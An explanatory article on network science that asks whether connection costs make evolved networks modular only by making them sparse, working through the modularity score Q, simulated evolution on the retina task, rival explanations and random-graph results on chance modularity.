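# Does sparsity explain why connection costs produce modular networks?

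## Background: modular networks, sparse networks and connection costs

A network consists of nodes and the connections between them. Biologists describe nervous systems, gene regulation, metabolism and protein interactions as networks, and many of these networks are modular, meaning that their nodes form clusters with many connections within each cluster and few between clusters. One of several proposed explanations is based on connection costs, such as the material needed to build a nerve fibre and the energy needed to run it. In computer simulations of evolution, networks often become modular when there is a penalty for connections, but usually do not without one.

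It is less clear how the penalty makes networks modular. It might do so only by reducing the number of connections, if networks with few connections are modular far more often than networks with many. Judging this idea requires keeping "sparse" and "modular" distinct, because they name different properties.

### Density and sparsity

The density of a network is the share of its possible connections that are present, and its sparsity is one minus the density. If any pair of nodes can be connected, a network of six nodes has fifteen possible connections, so with seven present its density is 7/15, about 0.47, and its sparsity is about 0.53. In a feed-forward network, the nodes sit in layers and connections run only from one layer to the next, so two nodes in the same layer do not count as a possible pair. Natural networks can be very sparse. In *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness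 and Modularity in Biological Systems*, Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013) put the density of gene regulation networks in bacteria and yeast below 1 per cent.

Two networks with the same density can differ in modularity. A simple modular network consists of two triangles of three nodes each, joined by a single connection between a corner of one and a corner of the other. A non-modular network can be made from six nodes in a ring, each connected to its two neighbours, with one more connection straight across the ring between two opposite nodes. No group of nodes in this second network stands apart from the rest. Both networks have six nodes and seven connections, and therefore the same density. They also have the same pattern of degrees (a node's degree is the number of connections it has), with two nodes of degree three and four of degree two, so they differ only in how their connections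 are arranged. Friedlander and colleagues make the general point that modular networks are essentially sparse, while a sparse network may spread its few connections evenly and have no modules.

### The modularity score Q

Newman and Girvan introduced the usual measure of modularity in 2004, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*. Their algorithms for finding clusters always returned some division of the network, even when the network was completely random, and they wanted a way to tell a good division from a poor one. The score, Q, belongs to a network together with one particular way of dividing its nodes into modules:

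$$Q = \sum_{s} \left[ \frac{l_s}{L} - \left( \frac{d_s}{2L} \right)^2 \right]$$

L is the number of connections in the whole network, and the sum runs over the modules s. For each module, l_s is the number of connections with both ends inside it, and d_s is the sum of its nodes' degrees. The first term is the share of all connections that fall inside the module. The second is the share expected if connections were placed at random while every node kept its degree. The L connections have 2L ends, and d_s of them are in the module, so each end of a random connection has a chance of about d_s/2L of being in the module. The chance that both ends are in the module is therefore about (d_s/2L)².

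McDiarmid and Skerman (2019), in *Modularity of Erdős-Rényi random graphs*, call the total of the second terms the "degree tax". Without this tax, putting every node into one module would always get the highest score, because that module contains all the connections, even though the division is uninformative. The tax reduces its score to 1 − 1 = 0.

The network of two triangles has seven connections and so fourteen ends. Six of the seven connections, or 0.857, lie inside the triangles, three in each. Each triangle holds seven of the fourteen ends, so the expected share of connections inside it is (7/14)² = 0.25, or 0.5 for both triangles. Q is 0.857 − 0.5, or about 0.36.

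We can number the nodes of the ring from 1 to 6, with the extra connection between 1 and 4, and divide them into the halves 1-2-3 and 4-5-6. Four of the seven connections lie inside a half and the expected share is again 0.5, so Q is 0.07. This is a fixed-partition Q, because we chose the division in advance. The best division puts 1, 2, 3 and 4 in one module and 5 and 6 in the other, which keeps five connections inside modules and gives a Q of 0.12. This is the optimised Q, the highest value over all possible divisions, and it is what most papers mean by "the modularity" of a network.

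A network of six nodes can be divided in only 203 ways, few enough for a computer to check them all. The number of divisions grows very quickly with network size, and finding the one with the highest modularity is computationally hard, so researchers use approximations for larger networks. *Modularity and community structure in networks* (Newman, 2006) describes a common one, which searches for the best division using the eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the network.

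Newman and Girvan found that networks with strong community structure typically have a Q between about 0.3 and 0.7. The number of modules also limits Q. McDiarmid and Skerman prove that the degree tax on a division into k modules is at least 1/k, so a network that falls into two separate halves can score at most 0.5 on that division. According to *Quality functions in community detection* (2007), the maximum Q usually grows with the size of the network, which makes it meaningless to compare the Q of networks of very different sizes. Random networks can also reach a high Q by chance, and sparser ones do so more easily. One remedy is to compare a network's Q with the mean Q of random networks that have the same nodes, connections and degrees. A z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the network's Q exceeds that mean. Normalised modularity, as the biologists Nadav Kashtan and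 Uri Alon defined it in 2005, instead divides the excess over the mean by the largest excess that a network of this kind could reach, so that 0 means no more modular than the random mean and 1 means as modular as possible.

### Modules in the wiring and modules in the task

Q depends only on the wiring diagram, so it measures structural modularity. Many biologists care more about functional modularity, the match between a network's modules and the separate parts of its task. A heart and a liver are modules in both senses, since each is a compact part of the body with its own job. A simulated network can have structural modularity without functional modularity, because its nodes may cluster in ways unrelated to the problem it solves.

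Functional modularity also requires a task that has parts. Friedlander and colleagues call a goal modular when specific groups of inputs affect specific groups of outputs. A task that needs information from every input at once cannot be divided this way, so we can study only the structural modularity of networks that perform it.

### What connections cost

The main evidence for a link between connection costs and modules comes from Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*. They list the costs of a connection as making it, maintaining it, the energy to transmit signals along it and the delay before a signal arrives, all of which grow with the number and length of connections. The best evidence that organisms face selection to keep these costs down comes from blood vessels and nervous systems. Several studies of nervous systems suggest that evolution has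 minimised the total length of the wiring, by avoiding long connections or by placing the neurons well. According to *Principles of brain connectivity organization* (2006), however, brains combine short processing pathways with wiring that is mostly short but not strictly minimal. The benefit of some long fibres presumably outweighs their cost, because they spare a signal many intermediate steps.

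The case for connection costs is more speculative in networks without physical wires. Clune and colleagues suggest that an extra step in a signalling pathway might delay a critical response, that the DNA near a gene has room for only so many regulating proteins, and that each interaction between proteins takes up surface that another could have used. They present these as hypotheses for future work. The argument that connection costs produce modules is therefore better supported for brains than for gene networks, even where the gene networks are just as sparse.

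The idea that organisms economise on neural wiring is more than a century old. In *Textura del sistema nervioso* (1899), Santiago Ramón y Cajal, a founder of neuroscience, set out laws of economy for nervous systems, according to which pathways are as short as possible to save time, fibres save material by leaving the cell at the point that best suits their destination, and cell bodies are packed to save space. Georg Striedter took up wiring in *Principles of Brain Evolution* (2005), whose central theme, according to *Precis of Principles of Brain Evolution*, is that changes in absolute brain size go together with many other changes, including changes in neuronal connections. Clune and colleagues credit both men with the hypothesis that selection to reduce connection costs might produce modules as a side effect. Nobody had tested this in an evolutionary setting before 2013. The closest earlier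 work was a 1992 study by Jacobs and Jordan, in which simulated neural networks became more modular when they learned a task under a preference for short connections, but a later attempt with other learning algorithms did not reproduce the result.

Simulated evolution that selected for performance alone mostly produced non-modular networks. According to Friedlander and colleagues, even simulations that start from a modular solution typically drift away from it, since non-modular solutions are usually much more common and sometimes perform better. Modules did appear under special conditions, such as when Kashtan and Alon kept changing the goal during evolution but built each goal from the same subgoals. It is hard to say how often natural environments change in this way, whereas connection costs are always present in every nervous system, which is part of their appeal as an explanation.

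### Simulated evolution and the retina task

A simulation of evolution begins with a population of networks, usually generated at random. The computer scores each network on a task and selects parents, favoring networks with higher scores. The parents' offspring are copies with random changes, called mutations. Each round of scoring, selection and copying is called a generation. Clune and colleagues used populations of 1,000 networks, ran them for 25,000 generations, and repeated each experiment 50 times with different random numbers.

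Mutation gave each copied network a 20 per cent chance of gaining one connection and a 20 per cent chance of losing one, and it could shift the network's remaining numerical settings up or down by a step. Because gains and losses were equally likely, mutation itself did not favour sparse networks.

Any such tendency had to come from selection. In the performance-only treatment, selection compared networks by their score on the task. The performance-and-cost treatment added connection cost as a second objective. One network beat another if it was no worse on either objective and better on at least one. Because performance presumably matters more to an organism than connection cost, the cost counted in only a quarter of the comparisons, chosen at random, and performance alone decided the rest. By default, the cost was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, with inputs and outputs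 at fixed positions and the other nodes placed to minimize that sum. In a second version, the cost was the number of connections.

The main test problem, the retina task, came from earlier work by Kashtan and Alon. A network receives eight inputs, representing the pixels of a tiny retina, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on the left half count as objects, as do certain slightly different patterns on the right half. In the standard version, the network must detect whether there is an object on both sides. In a variant, it must detect whether there is one on either side. Each pixel is on or off, so there are 256 possible patterns, and performance is the percentage the network gets right. The two halves of the problem are independent until the last step, so a network could detect left objects in one cluster of nodes and right objects in another, then combine the results.

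The networks are feed-forward, with three hidden layers of up to eight, four and two nodes between the inputs and a single output. That makes 64 + 32 + 8 + 2 = 106 possible connections. Each connection present has a weight of −2, −1, 1 or 2; negative weights inhibit and positive weights excite. A node multiplies each incoming signal by its weight, adds the results to its own threshold, and passes the total through a steep curve whose output lies between −1 and 1. A final output of zero or more counts as "yes". There are about 10⁹⁰ such networks, too many to examine one by one.

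The task also allows a test of functional modularity. Clune and colleagues split each evolved network into the two modules that gave the highest Q, then checked whether the left and right pixels were in different modules. The split uses only the wiring, so a match with the task is evidence of functional modularity. They also looked for internal nodes whose output always matched the correct answer to the left or right question.

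On this task, the networks that evolved under a connection cost became much more modular than the others. Clune and colleagues concluded that modular networks evolve because "their sparse connectivity has lower connection costs". That explanation is consistent with two mechanisms. Selection may favour modular wiring because it has a lower connection cost. Or the cost may remove connections regardless of their arrangement, and the networks end up modular because most sparse networks happen to be. The two six-node networks, the pair of triangles and the ring with its crossbar, both have seven connections. If the cost is the number of connections, selection for a low cost would not favour the triangles. If the cost is length, the triangles may well have the lower cost, depending on where the nodes sit. A task that comes in two halves might also produce a network with two halves, whatever the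 connection cost.

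## The sparsity argument and its rivals

Livingston, Bernatskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Modularity and sparsity*, used the name "modularity–sparsity hypothesis" for the idea that a connection cost produces modules by making networks sparse. They traced the idea to Clune, Mouret and Lipson. As they state it, a rise in sparsity makes it easier for modularity to rise, not the reverse.

The direction of causation matters because modular networks are sparse whatever made them modular. Ten nodes in two separate halves of five can have at most 20 of their 45 possible connections, a density of 0.44. If a task caused the halves to separate, the network would lose the connections between them and become sparser. A correlation between sparsity and modularity therefore fits either direction, and to tell which is right, an experimenter has to change one property and measure the other.

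The argument has four premises:

1. A cost on connections removes connections.
2. A larger share of networks is modular among those with few connections than among those with many.
3. Search tends to find the kind of network that is common in the region it searches.
4. Enough of the modular networks in the sparse region also solve the task.

### Does a cost remove connections?

A connection cost need not produce sparse networks that work. If the cost has too little weight in selection, small gains in performance outweigh any reduction in cost. If it has too much, selection favours networks with too few connections to work. A network may also have reached a point where losing any single connection makes it perform worse, so it would have to lose several at once to lower its cost without harming performance. When the cost depends on connection length, evolution can lower it by replacing long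 connections with short ones without reducing their number.

In the retina experiments, the connection cost did make the networks sparser. Other ways of removing connections are less reliable. When Clune and colleagues dropped the cost and made mutation up to ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one, the evolved networks had no fewer connections than before. Frequent removal by mutation is evidently not enough if selection keeps the offspring that did not lose connections.

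### Counting modular networks

The premise about shares follows from counting. If any two of ten nodes can be connected, there are 45 possible connections. When the nodes are divided into two fixed halves of five, 20 of these connections lie inside a half and 25 cross between the halves. The strictest kind of modular network has no crossing connections.

With 5 connections, there are 1,221,759 possible networks, of which 15,504 (1.3 per cent) have no crossing connection. With 15 connections, the number with none crossing is again 15,504, because choosing which 15 of the 20 inside places to fill is the same as choosing which 5 to leave empty. But there are about 345 billion possible networks, so the share of modular networks is about one in 22 million, roughly 280,000 times smaller.

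We can see why by adding connections one at a time. The first has 20 inside places among 45, a chance of 0.44 of landing inside. Each connection that lands inside uses up one of those places. If the first fourteen all do so, the fifteenth has only 6 inside places among the 31 that are left, a chance of 0.19. A dense network has to avoid crossing more often, and the chance of avoiding it gets worse each time. For L connections the share is

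$$\prod_{i=0}^{L-1} \frac{20-i}{45-i}$$

The result holds even if the halves are not chosen in advance. Ten nodes can be split into two equal halves in 126 ways. With 5 connections, 78 per cent of networks can be split in at least one of these ways without cutting a connection, compared with about one in 177,000 networks with 15 connections.

That 78 per cent is somewhat suspect, though, because much of the measured modularity is just disconnection. Joining ten nodes into one piece takes at least nine connections, so a network with five connections is in at least five pieces, often including nodes with no connections at all, and may be unable to do any task.

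A fairer count includes only networks that join all ten nodes. These need at least one crossing connection, so the most modular ones have exactly one. With 9 connections, 100 million networks join all the nodes, and one in 256 of them has a single connection between the two fixed halves. With 16 connections, fewer than one in a million does. The share still falls several thousand-fold, so the premise holds, but the effect is much smaller than in the first count.

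Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, imposed a similar condition on layered networks with eight inputs and one output, requiring a path from every input to the output. They generated 20,000 random networks for each possible number of connections. Networks with lower connection costs tended to be more modular. This supports the premise for networks that could in principle use all their inputs, but nobody scored these networks on a task.

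### Sparse networks are lopsided in both directions

Sparse networks are also more likely than dense ones to have every connection crossing between the fixed halves. With 5 connections, 53,130 of the ten-node networks (4.3 per cent) are like this, more than three times the share with no crossing connections. With 15 connections, the share in which every connection crosses is less than 0.001 per cent. A sparse network is more likely than a dense one to be lopsided with respect to any given pair of halves, but its connections may fall mostly between the halves or mostly within them.

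Espinosa-Soto (2018) shows the same thing with Q in *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*. He generated 3,000 random networks of ten nodes with 20 connections and 3,000 with 50. These were gene networks, in which connections have a direction and a gene can regulate itself, so 100 connections are possible. For one arbitrarily chosen division of the nodes, the mean Q was about zero in both sets, but the standard deviation was 0.10 in the sparse networks and 0.05 in the dense ones. When an algorithm looked for the best division of each network, the mean Q was 0.28 in the sparse networks and 0.14 in the dense ones.

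Sparsity raises the optimised Q because the best division can follow whatever uneven connections a network has by chance. It does not raise the average Q of a division chosen in advance, such as the left and right halves of the retina task. If evolved networks repeatedly have modules that match the parts of the task, something besides sparsity must have selected them.

### From counting to evolution

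Shares matter to evolution only if evolved networks somewhat resemble a random draw. One reason to expect this is that when many networks perform equally well, selection does not distinguish between them, and mutation moves the population among them. The population will then spend most of its time where most of these networks are.

In a model by Friedlander and colleagues, signals pass through two layers of connections, and the goal is for each output to depend only on its own input. The network can pass each signal straight through, or the first layer can mix the signals in any of the infinitely many ways that the second layer can undo. Modular solutions are a vanishing fraction of all solutions, and evolution with the usual kind of mutation, which adds a random number to a connection's strength, produces non-modular ones.

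The straight-through solution also uses the fewest connections, so a push towards sparsity would favour it. It uses the fewest only because the goal has separate parts. When a goal mixes its inputs, the sparsest solution need not be modular. Here sparsity and the task produce the modules together, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

However, selection can find extremely rare networks, and on the retina task it has to. Clune and colleagues generated more than two billion retina networks at random, and all of them performed poorly, while evolution routinely found networks that got at least 93 per cent of the patterns right. The share of modular networks among those that solve the task could be quite different from the share among all networks with the same number of connections. The first share is what matters here, and it can't be found by simple counting.

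The premise about performance can fail if the networks become too sparse to work. As Livingston and colleagues point out, a robot's controller cannot have a sparsity of one, because it would have no connections to link its inputs to its outputs. In the retina network, giving each of the eight pixels a path to the output takes at least 11 of the 106 possible connections: eight from the pixels to a single node, and one for each of the three remaining steps. Such a network can only take a weighted vote over the pixels, which is unlikely to be enough for the task. Keeping the left and right pixels separate until the output takes at least 14 connections. If only the number of connections mattered, the network without separate halves would have a slight advantage, and only the demands of the task would rule it out.

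The argument would also fail if most solvers in the sparse region were non-modular, which could happen if the task needs information from all its inputs together. Clune and colleagues looked for the best retina network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. They found perfect networks throughout, but among the networks with the lowest connection costs, the perfect ones were modular. Mengistu and colleagues made a similar map for a different task and found more high performers in the region that was both modular and hierarchical. Because these maps include only the best network found at each point, they show that modular solvers with low connection costs exist, which the argument requires, but not what share of the solvers with low connection costs is modular.

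### Rival explanations

**Harmful cross-connections.** In the sparsity argument, every connection is slightly harmful, regardless of which nodes it joins. In several other explanations, only connections between certain groups of nodes are harmful, and selection removes those. The biologist Günter Wagner and his colleagues suggested that this happens when selection holds one trait steady while pushing another to change, because connections between the genes for the two traits would interfere with both. Switching between goals built from the same subgoals, as in Kashtan and Alon's simulations, has a similar effect, because a network with few connections between its parts needs fewer mutations to adapt to each new goal.

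*Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, 2010) proposes how gene networks could become modular without a connection cost. Suppose a network must settle into one pattern of active genes in one type of cell and another pattern in a second type. Some genes are in the same state in both patterns, and the others switch. A gene that should stay the same will tend to switch if it is regulated mostly by genes that switch, and a gene that should switch will tend to stay the same if it is regulated mostly by genes that stay the same. Selection for both patterns therefore removes connections between the two groups.

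A task with several parts is not enough to make modular networks evolve. The retina task has two parts, but networks selected for performance alone did not become modular on it. Large modular networks are slightly more efficient than non-modular ones at tasks with several parts, but Tosh (2016), in *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?*, found that this advantage could not make modules evolve. The rival explanation therefore has to be that a connection between parts does enough harm for selection to act against it.

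In a stronger version, the task would set the level of modularity, and connection cost would fall only as far as the task allows. *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026) describes something like this in reservoir networks, which have fixed internal connections and learn only at the output. Selection for accurate forecasts drove connection cost down, while modularity stayed within a band. This conflicts with the sparsity argument if the cost fell because the networks had fewer connections, which should have raised modularity, but not if it fell because the connections were shorter or weaker.

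When the cost is the squared length of each connection, it also favours arrangements that keep connections short. The retina's eight pixels sit one unit apart in a row. A node that combines two neighbouring pixels can sit halfway between them, half a unit from each, so the horizontal part of its cost is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A node halfway between the two outermost pixels is 3.5 units from each, so the horizontal part of its cost is 24.5, or 49 times as much. A length cost therefore penalises combining the far left with the far right even when the number of connections is the same. It would favour clusters of nearby nodes whatever the task was. In the retina task, this explanation leads to the same prediction as the one based on harmful cross-connections, because the left pixels are both close together and part of one subproblem.

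Sparser networks have fewer parameters to search. With four possible weights per connection, and ignoring the thresholds, a retina network with 20 connections has 4²⁰ possible settings, about a trillion, and one with 40 has about 10²⁴. Clune and colleagues offered this as one reason why networks evolved with a connection cost performed better. It is mainly a rival explanation for the *benefits* of modularity, since modular networks may adapt quickly because they have few connections rather than because they are modular. Mengistu and colleagues concede that sparsity might account for some or all of the faster adaptation they observed in modular, hierarchical networks. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills without Forgetting Old Skills*, likewise could not rule out that sparsity itself reduces forgetting, although they thought that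 pressure for performance and pressure for sparsity together cause modularity.

An experimenter can distinguish these explanations by changing the number of connections, the kind of cost and the task one at a time. The z-score is the relevant measure because it corrects for the modularity that random sparse networks already have.

| Explanation | Fewer connections, without a cost | A length cost, with the number of connections held equal | A task that makes cross-connections harmful |
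|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity alone | Q rises, z-score stays near zero | No effect | No effect at equal density |
| Harmful cross-connections | z-score rises only if the task penalises crossing | No effect | z-score rises even in dense networks, and modules match the task |
| Short wiring | z-score stays near zero | z-score rises, and modules follow the nodes' positions | No effect |
| Fewer parameters | Performance improves, with or without modules | No effect | Sparse networks learn faster here and on other tasks |

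Few experiments are this clean, because a length cost usually changes the number of connections as well as their arrangement, and a harder task may need more connections. Clune and colleagues separated some of these factors by testing a cost based only on the number of connections and by shuffling the positions of the pixels. Modularity rose in both cases, so short wiring cannot be the whole explanation.

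### Sufficient, necessary or an amplifier

Espinosa-Soto distinguishes three possible meanings of "sparsity explains modularity." Sparsity may be *sufficient*, in which case real networks should be about as modular as random networks with the same number of connections, and their modularity z-scores should scatter around zero. It may be *necessary*, in which case modules could not evolve in dense networks. Or it may be an *amplifier*, which strengthens the effect of some other cause. Sparsity could be both necessary and an amplifier. He concludes that in gene regulatory networks it is neither sufficient nor necessary, but is an amplifier.

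Together, the four premises imply that sparsity is enough to explain the modularity. If search simply finds the most common kinds of network, evolved networks should be no more modular than random ones of the same density. A clearly positive z-score for modularity relative to those random networks means that the networks that solve the task are a biased sample, and that the task or the cost has favoured modular arrangements directly.

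Sparsity is trivially necessary for complete separation, since ten nodes split into two unconnected halves can have a density of at most 0.44. Espinosa-Soto tests a weaker and more interesting version of the claim by asking whether a dense network can become more modular than chance. In his ten-gene networks, 50 of the 100 possible connections lie within the two groups, so a network with 70 connections must have at least 20 that cross between them. A random one would have about 35. Selection could therefore reduce the number of crossing connections, even though it could never separate the groups completely.

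He suggests two reasons why sparsity would amplify the effect. First, a dense network has more cross-connections, and their number may hinder selection from removing them. Second, each cross-connection does less damage in a dense network. If a gene has one regulator in its own group and one in the other, of equal strength and opposite effect, the outside connection can cancel the right signal. If the gene has five regulators in its own group, all pushing it the right way, they outweigh the outside one and the gene still ends up in the correct state. Selection to remove the cross-connection is then weak.

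## What random graphs show about density and modularity

In the previous section, a network counted as modular only if at most one connection crossed between its halves. Most researchers instead use the optimised Q, which ranges from 0 to just below 1. It too tends to be higher in sparse networks, even when nobody has designed any modules into them.

### A ring has a high Q but no modules

Suppose n nodes form a ring, each connected to its two neighbours. Every node is in the same position as every other, so the ring has no natural boundaries. We can still cut it into k arcs of equal length. The ring has n connections, and cutting it breaks k of them, one between each arc and the next, so the share of connections inside the arcs is 1 − k/n. Each arc holds 1/k of all the connection ends, which makes its expected share 1/k², or 1/k for all the arcs together. Therefore

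$$Q = 1 - \frac{k}{n} - \frac{1}{k}$$

Dividing the 16-node ring into four equal arcs gives Q = 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5. No other division of this ring gives a higher Q; two or eight equal arcs give 0.375. A Q of 0.5 is in the middle of the range that Newman and Girvan found in networks with strong community structure.

*Maximizing Modularity is hard* (Brandes, Delling and colleagues) points out that this trade-off is built into Q. Larger modules keep more connections inside them, but smaller modules reduce the penalty that Q subtracts based on node degrees. In a ring of n nodes, the two effects balance when the ring is divided into √n arcs, which gives a Q of 1 − 2/√n. Q is 0.8 for a ring of 100 nodes and 0.98 for a ring of 10,000.

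A complete graph is the densest possible, with a connection between every pair of nodes. With 16 nodes it has 120 connections. If we divide it into four groups of four, 24 connections (0.2 of the total) lie inside the groups. The expected share is 0.25, so Q is −0.05. Every division into two or more modules scores below zero, so the best division is a single module, with a Q of 0.

But Q also depends on which nodes are connected. Connecting each node in a ring of 100 to its five nearest neighbours on each side, instead of one, gives the ring five times as many connections but only lowers Q from 0.8 to 0.65. Q stays high because a node's neighbours are mostly neighbours of each other. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, compare this to the road network of Europe, whose modules roughly correspond to countries because roads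 join places that are close together. A cost on the length of connections favours this kind of wiring, so it could produce a high Q without making a network very sparse.

Not every sparse network has a high Q. In a star, the only connections are between one central node and each of the others. A star of 16 nodes has 15 connections, the fewest that can join 16 nodes, but its Q is 0 because any module without the central node contains no connections. Two layers of nodes also have a Q of 0 if every node in one layer is connected to every node in the other. According to McDiarmid and Skerman (2026), in *On graphs with modularity zero or near-zero*, adding or removing a single connection raises the Q of such a network above zero, unless the layers are very small.

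In another example, the sparser of the two minimal retina networks from the previous section is the less modular one. It has 11 connections, sends all eight pixels to one node, and has an optimised Q of 0.26. The other network has 14 connections, keeps the left and right pixels separate until the output, and has a Q of 0.52.

### Why random networks score high

In an Erdős–Rényi random graph, each pair of nodes has the same probability p of being connected, independently of all other pairs, so any clusters arise by chance. In 2004, Guimerà and colleagues showed that the optimised modularity Q of such a graph can still be high.

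One of their examples has 200 nodes and a p of 0.02, so each node has about four connections. If we divided the nodes at random into seven equal modules, we would expect about eight connections inside each. The best division typically has about 36 in each, so about 252 of the network's 400 connections are inside modules. That is a share of 0.63, compared with an expected share of 1/7, or 0.14. Q is therefore about 0.49, almost the same as for the ring of 16.

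Any particular division is very unlikely to have that many connections inside its modules. But there are more than 10¹⁵⁰ ways to divide 200 nodes into seven groups of roughly equal size, and the search keeps the best. To estimate how good the best will be, Guimerà and colleagues calculated how many divisions of a random network should have a given number of connections inside each module. They then raised the number of connections until they expected only one such division. Their estimates agreed well with the Q values that a computer search found in sparse but connected random graphs.

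Clusters that arise by chance can make real ones hard to detect. In *When are networks truly modular?*, Reichardt and Bornholdt built test networks of 128 nodes in four groups of 32, with a mean degree of 16. The designed division has a Q of k/16 − 1/4, where k is the mean number of connections that a node has inside its own group. A random graph of the same density has an optimised Q of about 0.23, so the designed division scores higher only when k is above about eight. If the groups had no influence on the wiring, k would be about four. Between four and eight, the network does have modules, but the division with the highest Q is probably a different one. The paper's search algorithm also began to miss the designed groups when k fell to about eight.

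With a mean degree of 100, the Q expected by chance is only about 0.1, so designed groups stand out when about 35 of a node's 100 connections stay inside its group. In sparse networks, the share must be larger for groups to stand out, about half in the first example. A high Q is therefore weaker evidence of designed or evolved modules in a sparse network than in a dense one.

The effect also appears in networks where a few nodes have very high degree. Guimerà and colleagues simulated networks that grow one node at a time, with each new node connecting preferentially to nodes that already have many connections. Q was high in these networks too, though lower when each new node brought more connections.

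### How Q falls with the mean degree

Guimerà and colleagues estimated that the Q of a large random graph falls as the mean degree to the power −2/3. Reichardt and Bornholdt borrowed results from the physics of disordered magnets and made a different prediction:

$$Q \approx 0.97\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

Here np is approximately the mean degree, so when p is small, the predicted Q is about 0.97 divided by the square root of the mean degree. This gives 0.49 for a mean degree of 4, 0.24 for 16 and 0.10 for 100.

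McDiarmid and Skerman proved in 2019 that the square root is correct. They showed that there are two constants, a and b, such that whenever p is between 1/n and 0.99,

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{np}} < Q < \frac{b}{\sqrt{np}}$$

with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows. Quadrupling the mean degree therefore roughly halves Q, whereas under the earlier estimate it would have divided Q by about 2.5. The same result holds for random graphs with an exact number of connections, which is the more natural comparison for an evolved network.

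The theorem applies to large networks and gives the rate at which Q falls as mean degree rises, but not Q's exact value. For a fixed mean degree above 1, the proven lower bound on Q is 0.668 divided by the square root of the mean degree. This is consistent with the predicted coefficient of 0.97 but does not establish it. The theorem does not cover networks of ten or twenty nodes, or networks whose connections can only run between neighbouring layers.

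The modularity (Q) expected by chance in a random graph depends mainly on mean degree, not density. A random graph of 200 nodes with a density of 0.02 has a mean degree of about 4 and a predicted Q of 0.48. With 20,000 nodes and the same density, the mean degree is about 400 and the predicted Q is 0.05. In an experiment with a fixed number of nodes, density and mean degree rise and fall together, so either measure will do. The choice matters when we compare networks of different sizes, because two equally sparse networks can have very different amounts of chance modularity.

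Suppose we divide a random graph into halves. A node with 100 connections has about 50 to each half, and the typical deviation from 50 is 5, or 5 per cent of its connections. For a node with four connections, the typical deviation is 1, or 25 per cent. In general, the typical deviation for a node with d connections is 1/(2√d) of its connections. A search for modules uses these deviations by moving nodes to the half where they happen to have more connections.

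McDiarmid and Skerman used this idea to prove a lower bound on Q. They split the nodes into two arbitrary halves, which gives a Q close to zero, and fixed a third of the nodes in place. They paired each remaining node with one from the other half, and swapped a pair whenever the swap would increase the number of its connections to fixed nodes that fall within a half. Each pair adds an average number of these connections proportional to √(np), so the n/3 pairs add a number proportional to n√(np). Dividing by the total number of connections, about n²p/2, gives a gain in Q proportional to 1/√(np). The swaps do not increase the degree tax on average, so it does not cancel this gain.

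McDiarmid and Skerman also had to show that no other division could do much better. They used the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the network's connections, scaled by the degrees of the nodes. One eigenvalue is always 1. The largest of the others in absolute value limits how far any division can depart from the number of connections expected by chance, so Q can never exceed it. In random graphs that are not too sparse, this limit is at most about 4/√(np). In very sparse graphs, a few nodes of unusually low degree can make it too large to be useful. McDiarmid and Skerman removed these nodes and proved that doing so changes Q very little.

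When a random network's mean degree is at or below 1, Q approaches 1 as the network grows, provided that the number of connections also grows. The network consists of many small, separate pieces, so if each piece is a module, no connections cross between modules. The amount Q subtracts for connections expected by chance is also small, because no piece holds a large share of the connections. Just above a mean degree of 1, one piece begins to dominate, but Q is still high. At a mean degree of 1.1, for example, it is above 0.84 in large networks.

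As with the ten-node networks that had only five connections, this modularity comes mostly from disconnection. But a connected network can also have a Q close to 1. McDiarmid and Skerman cite a proof that this is true of large trees (connected networks with no loops), as long as no single node is connected to a sizeable share of the others. The ring is almost a tree, and like these trees it scores high because breaking only a few connections cuts it into large pieces.

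The 2026 paper by McDiarmid and Skerman covers the very dense networks that the earlier theorem left out. In a complete graph with an even number of nodes n, no division can score above zero until more than n/2 connections are removed. For 16 nodes, that means removing at least nine of the 120 connections. In a large random graph, Q is almost certainly 0 if nodes are missing, on average, fewer than one of their possible connections. If they are missing somewhat more than one on average, Q is positive but only of the order of 1/n.

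### Correcting for chance modularity

Guimerà and colleagues concluded that a network's modularity, Q, must always be compared with that of a random graph. They were criticising papers that had inferred an evolutionary cause from a high Q alone. McDiarmid and Skerman likewise count a network's modules as significant only if its Q exceeds the typical Q of a random graph of the same density.

Comparisons of Q need to match degrees as well as density, because degrees also affect Q. According to *Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution*, the Q of random graphs is roughly proportional to the mean of the square roots of the degrees, divided by the mean degree. If every node has a degree of 5, that ratio is 0.45. If half the nodes have a degree of 1 and half a degree of 9, the mean degree is still 5, but the ratio is 0.40. Networks with unequal degrees therefore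 have less modularity by chance than networks of the same density with equal degrees.

The z-score takes the degrees into account as well. Espinosa-Soto, who calls it the normalised modularity, calculates it as follows:

1. Find the Q of the network, using a search algorithm or a division chosen in advance.
2. Make 1,000 random copies of the network by repeatedly picking two connections and exchanging their ends. If A regulates B and C regulates D, then after the exchange A regulates D and C regulates B. Every node keeps its degree.
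3. Find the Q of each copy in the same way. For the optimised Q, the algorithm searches for a new best division of each copy. For a fixed partition, the division stays the same.
4. Take the mean and the standard deviation of the copies' Q values.
5. Subtract the mean from the network's own Q and divide the result by the standard deviation.

The two six-node networks from the background section are small enough for us to check every network with the same degrees. There are 54 ways to wire six nodes so that two particular nodes have degree three and the other four have degree two. Of these, 24 networks have an optimised Q of 0.12, 24 have 0.20, and the remaining six, which are all pairs of triangles joined by one connection, have 0.36. The mean is 0.185 and the standard deviation is 0.072, so the pair of triangles has a z-score of (0.357 − 0.185)/0.072 = 2.4, and the ring with its crossbar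 has a z-score of −0.9.

We should check how the copies' scores are distributed before reading a z-score as a probability. If they followed a bell curve, a z-score of 2.4 or more would occur by chance in about one network in 120. Here it occurs in six of 54, or one in nine, so a fairly high z-score can be common in small networks.

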